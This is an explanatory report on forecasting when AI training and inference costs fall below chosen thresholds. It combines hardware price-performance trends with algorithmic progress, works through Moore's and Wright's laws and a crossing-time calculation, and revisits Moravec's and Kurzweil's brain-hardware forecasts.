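# Forecasting when AI cost thresholds are crossed, from hardware prices alone and with algorithmic progress added

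## Thresholds, cost curves and the two ways AI gets cheaper

A crossing-time forecast estimates the year in which a falling cost will reach a fixed level. The forecaster takes today's cost, chooses the cost at which some event becomes possible (the threshold), and uses a rate of decline to calculate how many years the cost will take to reach it (the crossing time). In artificial intelligence, the cost is mostly that of computation. The event may be as modest as a small company being able to afford a model that only large laboratories can train now, or as large as machines doing most human work for less than people charge.

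The forecast date depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes will improve. In a hardware-only model, computation gets cheaper but algorithms stay as they are today. In a combined model, algorithms also improve, so the same result takes less computation each year and its cost falls below the threshold sooner.

### Computation and its price

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on forecasting, points out that people use "compute" to mean both a quantity of operations and the speed at which a machine performs them. The computation needed to train a model is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which many writers shorten to FLOPS.

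Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated it in a 2023 forecasting model by multiplying a leading chip's speed by its working life and dividing by an assumed price of $5,000. The result was about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

AI developers pay for computation at two stages. Training builds a model once, by adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, which costs money with each use. Forecasts of who can build a model depend on training costs, while those of whether AI will undercut human workers depend mainly on inference costs.

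### Why the curve becomes a straight line

Suppose training a certain model costs $1,000,000 today and the cost halves every year. It will be $500,000 after one year, $250,000 after two, $125,000 after three and $62,500 after four. It will cross a $100,000 threshold after about 3.3 years.

A cost that falls by the same factor each year, instead of by the same amount, falls exponentially. On an ordinary chart, the curve drops steeply and then flattens near zero, where it is hard to see when it crosses a threshold. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the drop from $1,000,000 to $100,000 takes up as much height as the drop from $100,000 to $10,000. The curve becomes a straight line that the forecaster can extend to the threshold. The gap is the height between today's cost and the threshold on this scale (formally, the natural logarithm of the ratio of today's cost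 to the threshold). Dividing the gap by the yearly drop on the same scale gives the time until the crossing, assuming the yearly factor stays the same.

A cost curve is also of little use unless the product being priced stays the same. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls the quantity such a curve should track "expenditure at fixed score", meaning the least spending needed to reach a chosen score on a test. A model that cannot reach that score at any price is left off the curve.

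*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the 2017 cost was exactly $1,000, it fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year, much faster than chips got cheaper.

### A better chip and a better method

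Pilz and colleagues attribute falling training costs to improvements in hardware price-performance and in algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. OpenAI defined progress in algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two ways AI gets cheaper. A training run needs 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run costs $1,000,000. Then a manufacturer releases a chip that provides twice as many FLOP per dollar, and researchers find a training method that needs half as many FLOP.

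| | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | $1,000,000 |
| New chip only | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | $500,000 |
| New method only | 5 × 10²³ | 10¹⁸ | $500,000 |
| Both | 5 × 10²³ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | $250,000 |

Together the two improvements cut the cost fourfold. The gains multiply because the cost is a fraction, and the chip doubles the denominator while the method halves the numerator. Adding the two 50% savings would wrongly give a cost of zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving is one step, the cost drops by two steps with both improvements and by one with either alone. If both improvements recurred every year, the cost would reach $100,000 in about 1.7 years, instead of 3.3 years with only one of them.

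Pilz and colleagues write the same relation as two functions applied in sequence. Hardware price-performance, *f_h*, converts an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, converts those operations into performance, so performance is *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)). Improving either function reduces the money needed for a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and increases the performance that a given sum buys, which they call the performance effect. A crossing-time forecast for a fixed capability is a forecast of the access effect. The performance effect occurs at the same time, which is why a developer with a large budget can stay ahead even as older capabilities become cheap.

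The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), every entrant uses eight H100 chips and aims at the same target, so faster times can come only from better training methods.

Even here the division is less clean than the table suggests. The contest measures time, and some entries may save time by keeping the chips busier without reducing the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes such savings separately as "optimizations", which include spreading work across many chips and storing numbers with fewer digits. They lower the cost without changing the FLOP count. Hardware gains can also depend on the training method. Pilz and colleagues note that chips built for lower-precision numbers raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, but a developer gets that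 gain only if the training method tolerates the lower precision. A forecaster must be careful to count each saving only once.

"Algorithmic" is also a loose word. Epoch AI counts better training data as algorithmic progress, but concedes that the term is probably a misnomer, since data may account for much of the gain. This report uses the usual term and includes data in it.

### Four kinds of threshold

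Forecasters have drawn the line in quite different places.

- Training a fixed capability within a small budget. The capability already exists, and the forecast concerns when many more people will be able to afford to reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues care about this threshold because a dangerous capability would spread the same way.
- Matching the brain's computation at an affordable price. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) set the price at roughly $100 an hour, as a round figure for human earnings, which over three years of continuous running comes to $2.6 million of hardware.
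- Reaching the computation thought necessary for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In Epoch AI's 2023 model the event arrives when algorithmic progress, multiplied by dollars invested and by FLOP per dollar, exceeds an estimated requirement.
- Running AI for less than a human wage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the line at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker.

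The transformative-AI threshold is an amount of computation, not a price, so the curve that reaches it rises. The crossing date also depends on spending growth, the factor by which developers' spending on computation increases each year. *Transformative AI and Compute* treats spending as a third factor, independent of the hardware, that multiplies with the other two. Spending growth doesn't affect when a threshold such as "trainable for $100,000" is crossed, because the threshold already fixes the budget.

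Much of the uncertainty comes from the threshold itself. Estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS, and AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* converted that range, at the prices of its day, to between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion of equipment. Measuring chip prices more precisely cannot make up for a range that wide. The budget threshold is much less uncertain, because someone has already trained the model and the amount of computation used is, at least in principle, on record.

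A person usually has to check the AI's work, which complicates the wage threshold. In the economic model of *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI exactly when the cost of computation plus the cost of human review does not exceed the cost of a person doing the whole task. Halving the price of computation has the same effect on that comparison as doubling the AI's efficiency, and neither changes the cost of review. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory on this difference. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall.

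There is also no single wage line for all work. On the NanoGPT problem, METR (2026) estimated that spending on people yields more than spending on AI agents once the budget passes a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the agent.

### What a hardware-only model is for

Although algorithms also improve, leaving them out of a forecast isolates the effect of cheaper hardware. Chip prices have a long and fairly well-documented history, and a forecaster who changes nothing else can estimate when falling hardware prices alone would bring the cost down to the threshold. The difference between that date and the date from the combined forecast is how much sooner algorithmic progress brings the crossing.

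Forecasting from hardware alone is the older approach. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that the performance of AI machines improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated the threshold from the retina. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the retina's job, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

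Whether a hardware-only date is cautious, as people often assume, depends on the threshold. A page from the Foresight Institute, for instance, calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil's dates "the conservative baseline" because they rest on the assumption that engineers will have to copy the brain at the level of neurons and will find no computational shortcuts. If the threshold is training an existing model for $100,000, a working algorithm already exists. Cheaper chips will eventually be enough, and better algorithms can only bring the date forward, so the hardware-only date is the latest possible one as long as chip prices keep falling at the assumed rate.

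The brain threshold carries no such guarantee, because hardware that matches the brain is of little use without software to match. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) therefore treats how to create the software as a separate question from when the hardware will arrive. Grace (2015) later calculated from Moravec's estimate that brain-equivalent hardware would have become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009, but no robot revolution had followed. Either Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, or some conversion or price was wrong, or hardware mattered less than he supposed. The failure doesn't show which of these is true, but it does show that a date based only on hardware can be too early for the event people care about.

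A late date is a cautious assumption for an investor who needs the technology to arrive, but a reckless one for a government preparing for the spread of a dangerous capability. Algorithmic progress is also probably a large omission from a forecast based on hardware prices alone. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

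### "Dual convergence" and effective compute

Combined models go by several names. "Dual convergence" is an informal one, for two trends that approach the same threshold together. Another is "colliding exponentials", from the online essay *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, which adds growing budgets as a third trend. Research papers usually use the terms "combined hardware and algorithmic progress" or "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an algorithmic multiplier to convert physical compute into effective compute. With the training method from the table, 10²⁴ physical FLOP count as 2 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, because the old method would have needed twice as many operations to match its performance.

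The equivalence has a limit. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes an existing capability much cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't let the same developers surpass the larger model's capability. Algorithmic progress therefore has a frontier rate, which is the rate among the most advanced developers, and a catch-up rate, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the catch-up rate from the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. Forecasting when today's best model will cost $100,000 to train requires the catch-up rate, while forecasting when someone will first build transformative AI requires the frontier rate.

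## How fast computation gets cheaper

Both kinds of forecast need a value for *h*, the factor by which the computation a dollar buys grows each year. Published estimates run from about 1.2× to 1.6× per year, and small differences compound. After ten years, a dollar buys 14 times as much computation if *h* is 1.3× and 54 times as much if it is 1.49×. Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher chose to measure.

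### What goes into the measurement

Analysts usually start by dividing a chip's speed by its price. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* tracks this ratio for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). Across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means it grew 1.33× per year. The rate was 1.40× per year for 26 models common in machine-learning research and 1.26× for the best-value model of each month. Each model counted once, regardless of how many units it sold.

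Most analysts use purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Some chips have had no public purchase price, because their owners only rented them out. For those, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) starts from the cloud rental price and assumes the provider makes a 40% profit margin. A small company that wants to train one model will probably rent, so it pays for the electricity, the building and the provider's margin as well as the chip. Its costs fall as fast as chip prices only if those other costs fall at the same rate.

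Numerical precision can change the result more than any of the factors above. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they calculate faster when they use fewer bits. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis found that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, raised a chip's peak speed about eightfold on average. That equals about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate, but a developer gets this gain only once. A data series that covers only 32-bit speed leaves the gain out, and switching formats partway through a series makes the gain look like part of the trend.

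One remedy is to multiply speed by the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 1,980 trillion in 8-bit format. Both come to about 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second, so halving the bits does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

These are peak speeds from manufacturers' specification sheets. In training, developers typically achieve between 20% and 70% of the peak. Peak speeds therefore overstate how much computation a dollar buys, but the growth rate is unaffected if that share stays constant. The share may fall, because chips can't reach their peak speed while waiting for data, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while speed doubled every 2.3 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first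 century progress in computing*, used benchmarks built from real applications instead of peak speeds. They studied mainly conventional processors and found that the price of computation was still falling quickly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. In Epoch AI's latest series, price-performance grew 1.49× per year after adjusting for inflation and 1.45× before. The adjusted rate suits a threshold of $100,000 in today's dollars, and the unadjusted rate suits a budget that stays at $100,000 even as prices rise.

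### Epoch AI's estimate since 2023

That series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold, in bit-operations per second, and divides it by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

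When chips are weighted by their share of spending, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by late 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 1.49× per year, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. At the central rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

Price-performance rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Individual chips hardly got cheaper. An H100 offered only 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, and part of that gain came from inflation. The average rose mainly because buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, whose GB200 and GB300 chips offered 1.76 and 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. The averages and shares below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's quarterly data.

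| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its late-2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The estimate therefore mostly measures one change of chip generation, and the rate depends on when the series starts and ends. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives 1.40× per year instead of 1.49×. In the final quarter of 2025, when most buyers were already on Blackwell, the average rose by about 2%. Epoch AI calculated its interval by refitting the curve to resampled data. Neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so the twelve quarters hold less information than twelve independent measurements would. The interval is therefore probably too narrow as a guide to the next ten years.

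Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips and counts the accelerator card or module without the server around it. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the average, but a customer renting one also pays Google's margin.

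The late-2025 average is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, counting only the chip (own calculation). This assumes 16-bit arithmetic, two years of continuous use and 40% of peak speed. Changing these assumptions shifts the starting point of the cost curve but not its slope.

### Why earlier work used about 1.3×

Three older measurements agree on a slower rate. The first is the 1.33× per year for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, a period for which a doubling time of about 2.5 years was judged the best description. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reached nearly the same figure for leading data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and its internal connections. For whole installations, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that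 between 2019 and early 2025 the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× per year and their hardware cost 1.9× per year. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.32× per year (own calculation). The hardware cost includes processors and network switches.

Part of the gap between 1.3× and 1.49× comes from the years the datasets cover. All three older datasets end before Blackwell chips accounted for most of the spending, and Epoch AI's series would have given much less than 1.3× if it had ended in mid-2024.

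Weighting by spending also affects the estimated rate. The GPU study found faster progress among machine-learning chips but preferred the slower rate, because laboratories might have been spending more to get better GPUs, a change in purchasing rather than in the hardware. The newer method weights by spending, so it counts such a shift in full. That makes it suitable for estimating what the average AI dollar buys, but it can overstate how fast the technology improves while buyers are catching up with the best chips.

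The estimated rate also depends on the unit of performance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, and performs about 200 times as well, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also about 1.49× per year (own calculation), so the faster rate is not limited to the years since 2023. But the P100 had no tensor cores, so the comparison includes the one-off jump from their introduction, which the 32-bit series leaves out.

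For a forecast of two or three years, 1.49× is a reasonable central value. For a longer forecast, 1.3× should get at least as much weight as 1.49×, because it is based on more chip generations and, in two of the three measurements, on the price of equipment a developer can use.

### Two rules for extending the trend

A forecaster who has settled on a rate still has to decide what drives it. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made his famous observation about computer chips in 1965. Economists who study technology now use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any cost that falls by a constant factor each year. If *C*₀ is today's cost of a unit of computation, the cost after *t* years is

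*C* = *C*₀ × *h*^(−*t*).

Only the calendar matters in this rule. The cost falls at the same pace whether manufacturers sell a thousand chips or a billion.

The alternative is older. Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant share each time the total number built doubled. The usual explanation is that producers learn by doing. With *x* for cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, Wright's law (or the learning curve) is

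*C* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*),

where *B* is a constant and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.5, for instance, the cost falls by 29% per doubling.

The two rules look like rival theories, but they give identical forecasts if production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows by a factor *q* each year, so that *x* = *x*₀ × *q*^*t*. Putting this into Wright's law gives

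*C* = *B* × *x*₀^(−*w*) × *q*^(−*wt*).

Everything before the last term is constant, and the last term shrinks by the same factor every year, as in Moore's law. The yearly factors match when *h* = *q*^*w*, or *w* = ln *h* ÷ ln *q*. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

If annual production grows by a steady percentage, the running total soon grows at about the same rate. For example, if a factory makes 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units in successive years, its running total is 1, 3, 7 and then 15, which soon roughly doubles each year. The running total usually looks even more like a steady exponential than annual production does, because it smooths out good and bad years.

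### Which rule forecasts better

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the rules on 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past year, they fitted the formulas using only earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They also found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of *w* clustered tightly around those Sahal's formula predicts.

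The researchers also tried a formula in which cost depended only on current annual production, as it would if only economies of scale mattered. It forecast worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters too. Another formula combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. When two variables rise together, a regression can attribute the change in cost to them in almost any proportion and still fit past data.

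Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Their test favored Wright's law because it used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict along with costs. They conclude that Moore's law is more convenient and just as good when business continues as usual, while Wright's law is useful for estimating what would happen if production changed, provided that experience really causes costs to fall.

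The two laws can also err in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend-extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than forecast, both in forecasts based on the two laws and in those made by experts.

It is hard to establish whether experience causes the fall in costs, because cheaper products also sell more, which increases production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examined American military production during the Second World War, when military needs mostly determined output. Production rose sharply and then dropped, which helps separate the effect of experience from that of time. Monthly output of one Ford armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then fell sharply, but the labour needed per car kept declining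 as the total built rose. Across data that included costs for more than 500 products, the researchers attributed about half of the decline in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. The split varied a great deal between products, and tanks and ships are very different from AI chips, but this is some of the best evidence that neither experience nor time alone explains falling costs.

### Turning the chip trend into a learning rate

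The formula *w* = ln *h* ÷ ln *q* converts the trend in chip prices into a learning curve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5× per year. If cumulative sales grow at the same rate while price-performance grows 1.49×, then

*w* = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.399 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.435.

Each doubling of cumulative sales cuts the cost by about 26% (a factor of 2^(−0.435), or 0.74). At 2.5× growth a year, sales double about 1.3 times a year, which again gives a yearly improvement of 1.49×.

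If sales growth slows to 1.5× a year, perhaps because investors invest less or the electricity supply can't meet demand, price-performance would still improve 1.49× a year under Moore's law. Under the learning curve, it would improve by 1.5^0.435, or about 1.19× a year, and take nearly four years to double instead of 1.7. If experience accounts for half of the trend, as in the wartime data, the result lies between the two. The figures in this table are our own calculations.

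| What drives the fall in cost | *h* when cumulative sales grow 2.5× a year | *h* when they grow 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1.49× | 1.49× |
| Half time, half experience | 1.49× | 1.33× |
| Experience only | 1.49× | 1.19× |

The middle column has the same value in every row, so the choice of rule doesn't change a forecast in which sales keep growing as they have, but it matters a great deal if the forecast includes a slowdown.

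A slowdown would also take time to show up in prices. If annual sales had begun growing at 1.5× in 2026, cumulative sales would still have about doubled that year, because chips sold in 2025 made up most of all chips sold by then. The learning curve would then give an improvement of about 1.37× in the first year and 1.28× in the second, with later yearly improvements approaching 1.19×.

The 26% figure is rough for a similar reason. Epoch AI's 2.5× is the growth rate of quarterly sales, and cumulative sales grow at that rate only after several years of steady growth. Sales grew faster in 2023, at roughly 6× a year. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the cumulative total, leaving out chips sold before 2023, grew about 3.5× during 2025. With 3.5× in place of 2.5×, the cost falls by about 20% per doubling, and sales growth of 1.5× a year would eventually give an improvement of only 1.14× a year.

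Other kinds of computer hardware have had steeper learning curves. The exponents that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated imply a fall of about 44% per doubling for transistors, 38% for DRAM (the memory chips in most computers) and 47% for hard disks. AI chips look more like solar panels, at 23%. One possible reason is that Wright's law describes production costs, whereas Epoch AI mostly records what buyers pay. Those prices include Nvidia's high margins, and if the margins widened as demand surged, prices would have fallen more slowly than costs.

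The fit cannot show that experience made AI chips cheaper. Three years of data, dominated by one new generation of chips, are too few to separate the effect of production from the effect of time, especially as cumulative production rose throughout. The timing of the gains does not look much like steady learning either. Cumulative sales roughly doubled in the first half of 2024. On a 26% learning curve, that should have raised price-performance by about 35%, but price-performance rose by only about 9%. The large gains came when Blackwell arrived, and Nvidia had designed it well before most of those sales.

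## Calculating a crossing time from hardware alone

A forecaster who has a starting cost, a threshold and a value for *h* needs only a little algebra to get a date. If a training run costs *C*₀ today, the constant-rate rule known as Moore's law gives its cost after *t* years:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *h*^(−*t*).

The crossing time, *T*, is the value of *t* at which this cost equals the threshold, *K*:

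*C*₀ × *h*^(−*T*) = *K*.

Rearranging puts both costs on one side:

*h*^*T* = *C*₀ ÷ *K*.

Taking natural logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplier:

*T* × ln *h* = ln(*C*₀ ÷ *K*).

The right-hand side is the gap, *G*, so

*T* = *G* ÷ ln *h*.

*T* depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Making the threshold ten times lower adds about 5.8 years at 1.49× per year and 8.8 years at 1.3×, whether the run costs a million dollars today or a billion. If the cost is already below the threshold, *T* is negative and gives the time since the crossing. The formula assumes that *h* stays constant and, like any hardware-only model, that the run needs as many FLOP on the crossing date as it does today.

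### A large training run for $100,000

*How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a May 2026 paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The group takes this as the rough size of a leading model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus. The estimate comes from outside Anthropic, but the same steps would work with any other figure.

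An H100 at 40% utilisation (40% of its peak speed) performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The run therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which a hundred thousand H100s would finish in a month. At a rent of $1.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $105 million.

For the same run to cost $100,000, the price has to fall by a factor of 1,050, so *G* is ln 1,050, or 6.96. The crossing times below are this report's calculations, counted from May 2026.

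| *h* | ln *h* | Crossing time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× per year | 0.399 | 17.4 years | late 2043 |
| 1.3× per year | 0.262 | 26.5 years | late 2052 |

Counting halvings is a quick way to check these results. Ten halvings divide a cost by 1,024, which is close to 1,050, so the run's cost must halve about ten times. Each halving takes 1.7 years at the faster rate and 2.6 years at the slower one.

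The small difference between the two rates moves the crossing date by nine years. An error in the size of the run matters less. If the model actually took 10²⁵ FLOP, the crossing would come 5.8 years sooner at 1.49× per year.

### Rents do not always follow chip prices

The example starts from a rental price and extends it using Epoch AI's trend in purchase prices. This works only if rental and purchase prices stay in roughly constant proportion, which they did not in 2026.

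The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, so $1.50 was already cheap by May. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 in transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. A Chinese-language newspaper report, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), put the rise in rent over the year to November at nearly 60%.

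The H100's rental price still mattered after newer chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that some training jobs still get their best value from H100s, which keeps demand for them high. The market had turned again by late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

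At $2.74 an hour, the run costs about $192 million, which adds 1.5 years to the crossing time at 1.49× per year. Starting the count in October instead of May adds another five months, which moves the crossing date to autumn 2045 (own calculation).

The calculation can also start from the purchase price, which Epoch AI puts at $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. That equals two years of continuous rent at $1.50 an hour, or thirteen months at $2.74. A company that bought average AI chips of late 2025 and kept them in constant use for two years would spend about $45 million on chips for this run, excluding servers, buildings and electricity (own calculation).

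Moving from the lowest of these starting points, $45 million for bought chips, to the highest, $248 million at advertised rents, changes the date by a little over four years. That is less than half the change from switching between the two values of *h*. Rents high enough to repay the price of a chip in thirteen months should also lead more companies to buy chips to rent out, which would push rents back down. It seems reasonable to treat the 2026 spike as noise around the purchase-price trend in a forecast of fifteen years or more, but doing so in a two-year forecast would be a serious mistake.

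### Testing the formula on the past

MIT FutureTech also calculated what 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost on two earlier machines. ENIAC, built for the US Army, was the first programmable, electronic, general-purpose digital computer, and Titan was the world's largest supercomputer in 2012. For each, the group added the cost of electricity to the purchase price and converted the total to 2026 dollars.

| Year | Machine | Speed and use assumed | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
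|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | 500 FLOP per second, always at full speed, for 9 years | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 25% utilisation, for 7 years | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, 40% utilisation | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the world's current annual output. A large government could have afforded the 2012 figure, which would have paid for 67 Titans running for seven years (own calculation).

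MIT FutureTech describes the fall in cost from 1946 to 2012 as 719 trillion-fold. Its own dollar figures give about 719 billion-fold, so the published ratio is a thousand times too large. With the corrected ratio, the average rate over those 66 years is

*h* = (7.19 × 10¹¹)^(1/66) ≈ 1.51× per year,

which is very close to Epoch AI's figure for chips sold since 2023.

Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had known this rate and asked when the run would cost $105 million. The cost had to fall by a factor of 114, so *G* was 4.74. Dividing by ln 1.51 gives 11.4 years, or about 2024, but the cost didn't reach $105 million until 2026. The forecaster would also have predicted a 2026 cost of about $37 million, roughly a third of the actual figure. The actual rate from 2012 to 2026 was 1.40× per year (own calculations).

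An error of about two years in fourteen is good for such a simple method, but it's easy to read too much into the test. It uses only three machines, and the last price is a rent that soon changed. With the October rent of $2.74, the rate since 2012 drops to 1.34× per year and the forecast is about four years early instead of two. The comparison also overstates hardware progress, because Titan's peak speed is for 64-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit ones.

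More fundamentally, the test covers only the price of arithmetic. MIT FutureTech set aside the need for new algorithms and data. A government that spent $12 billion on Titans in 2012 would not have got a modern language model, because nobody yet knew how to build one.

### Forecasts of when hardware would match the brain

The best-known hardware-only forecasts used the same arithmetic with a much less certain threshold. Moravec estimated from the retina that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second). He reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and suggested a price of about $1,000 for the "brain".

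Moravec's paper gives the figures needed to redo the calculation. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so performance per dollar had to grow by a factor of 100 million, and *G* was 18.4. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An 18-month doubling time (1.59× per year) gives a date of about 2030, which fits his forecast that home computers would reach the threshold before then. A 12-month doubling time gives 2017, and a two-year doubling time gives 2043 (own calculations).

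Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had raised his threshold twice. He began in the 1970s with 10¹² operations per second, from a count of switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030.

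Between the last two versions, the performance he required per dollar rose a hundredfold. At an 18-month doubling time, that should have delayed the date by about ten years (own calculation). The date hardly moved, because newer data had persuaded him that computing costs were falling faster.

Kurzweil set a higher threshold and assumed faster progress. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he put the brain at about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, used 10¹⁶. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fits twentieth-century data with the curve

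*S* = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00),

where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023, and by around 2037 a single cent buys as much.

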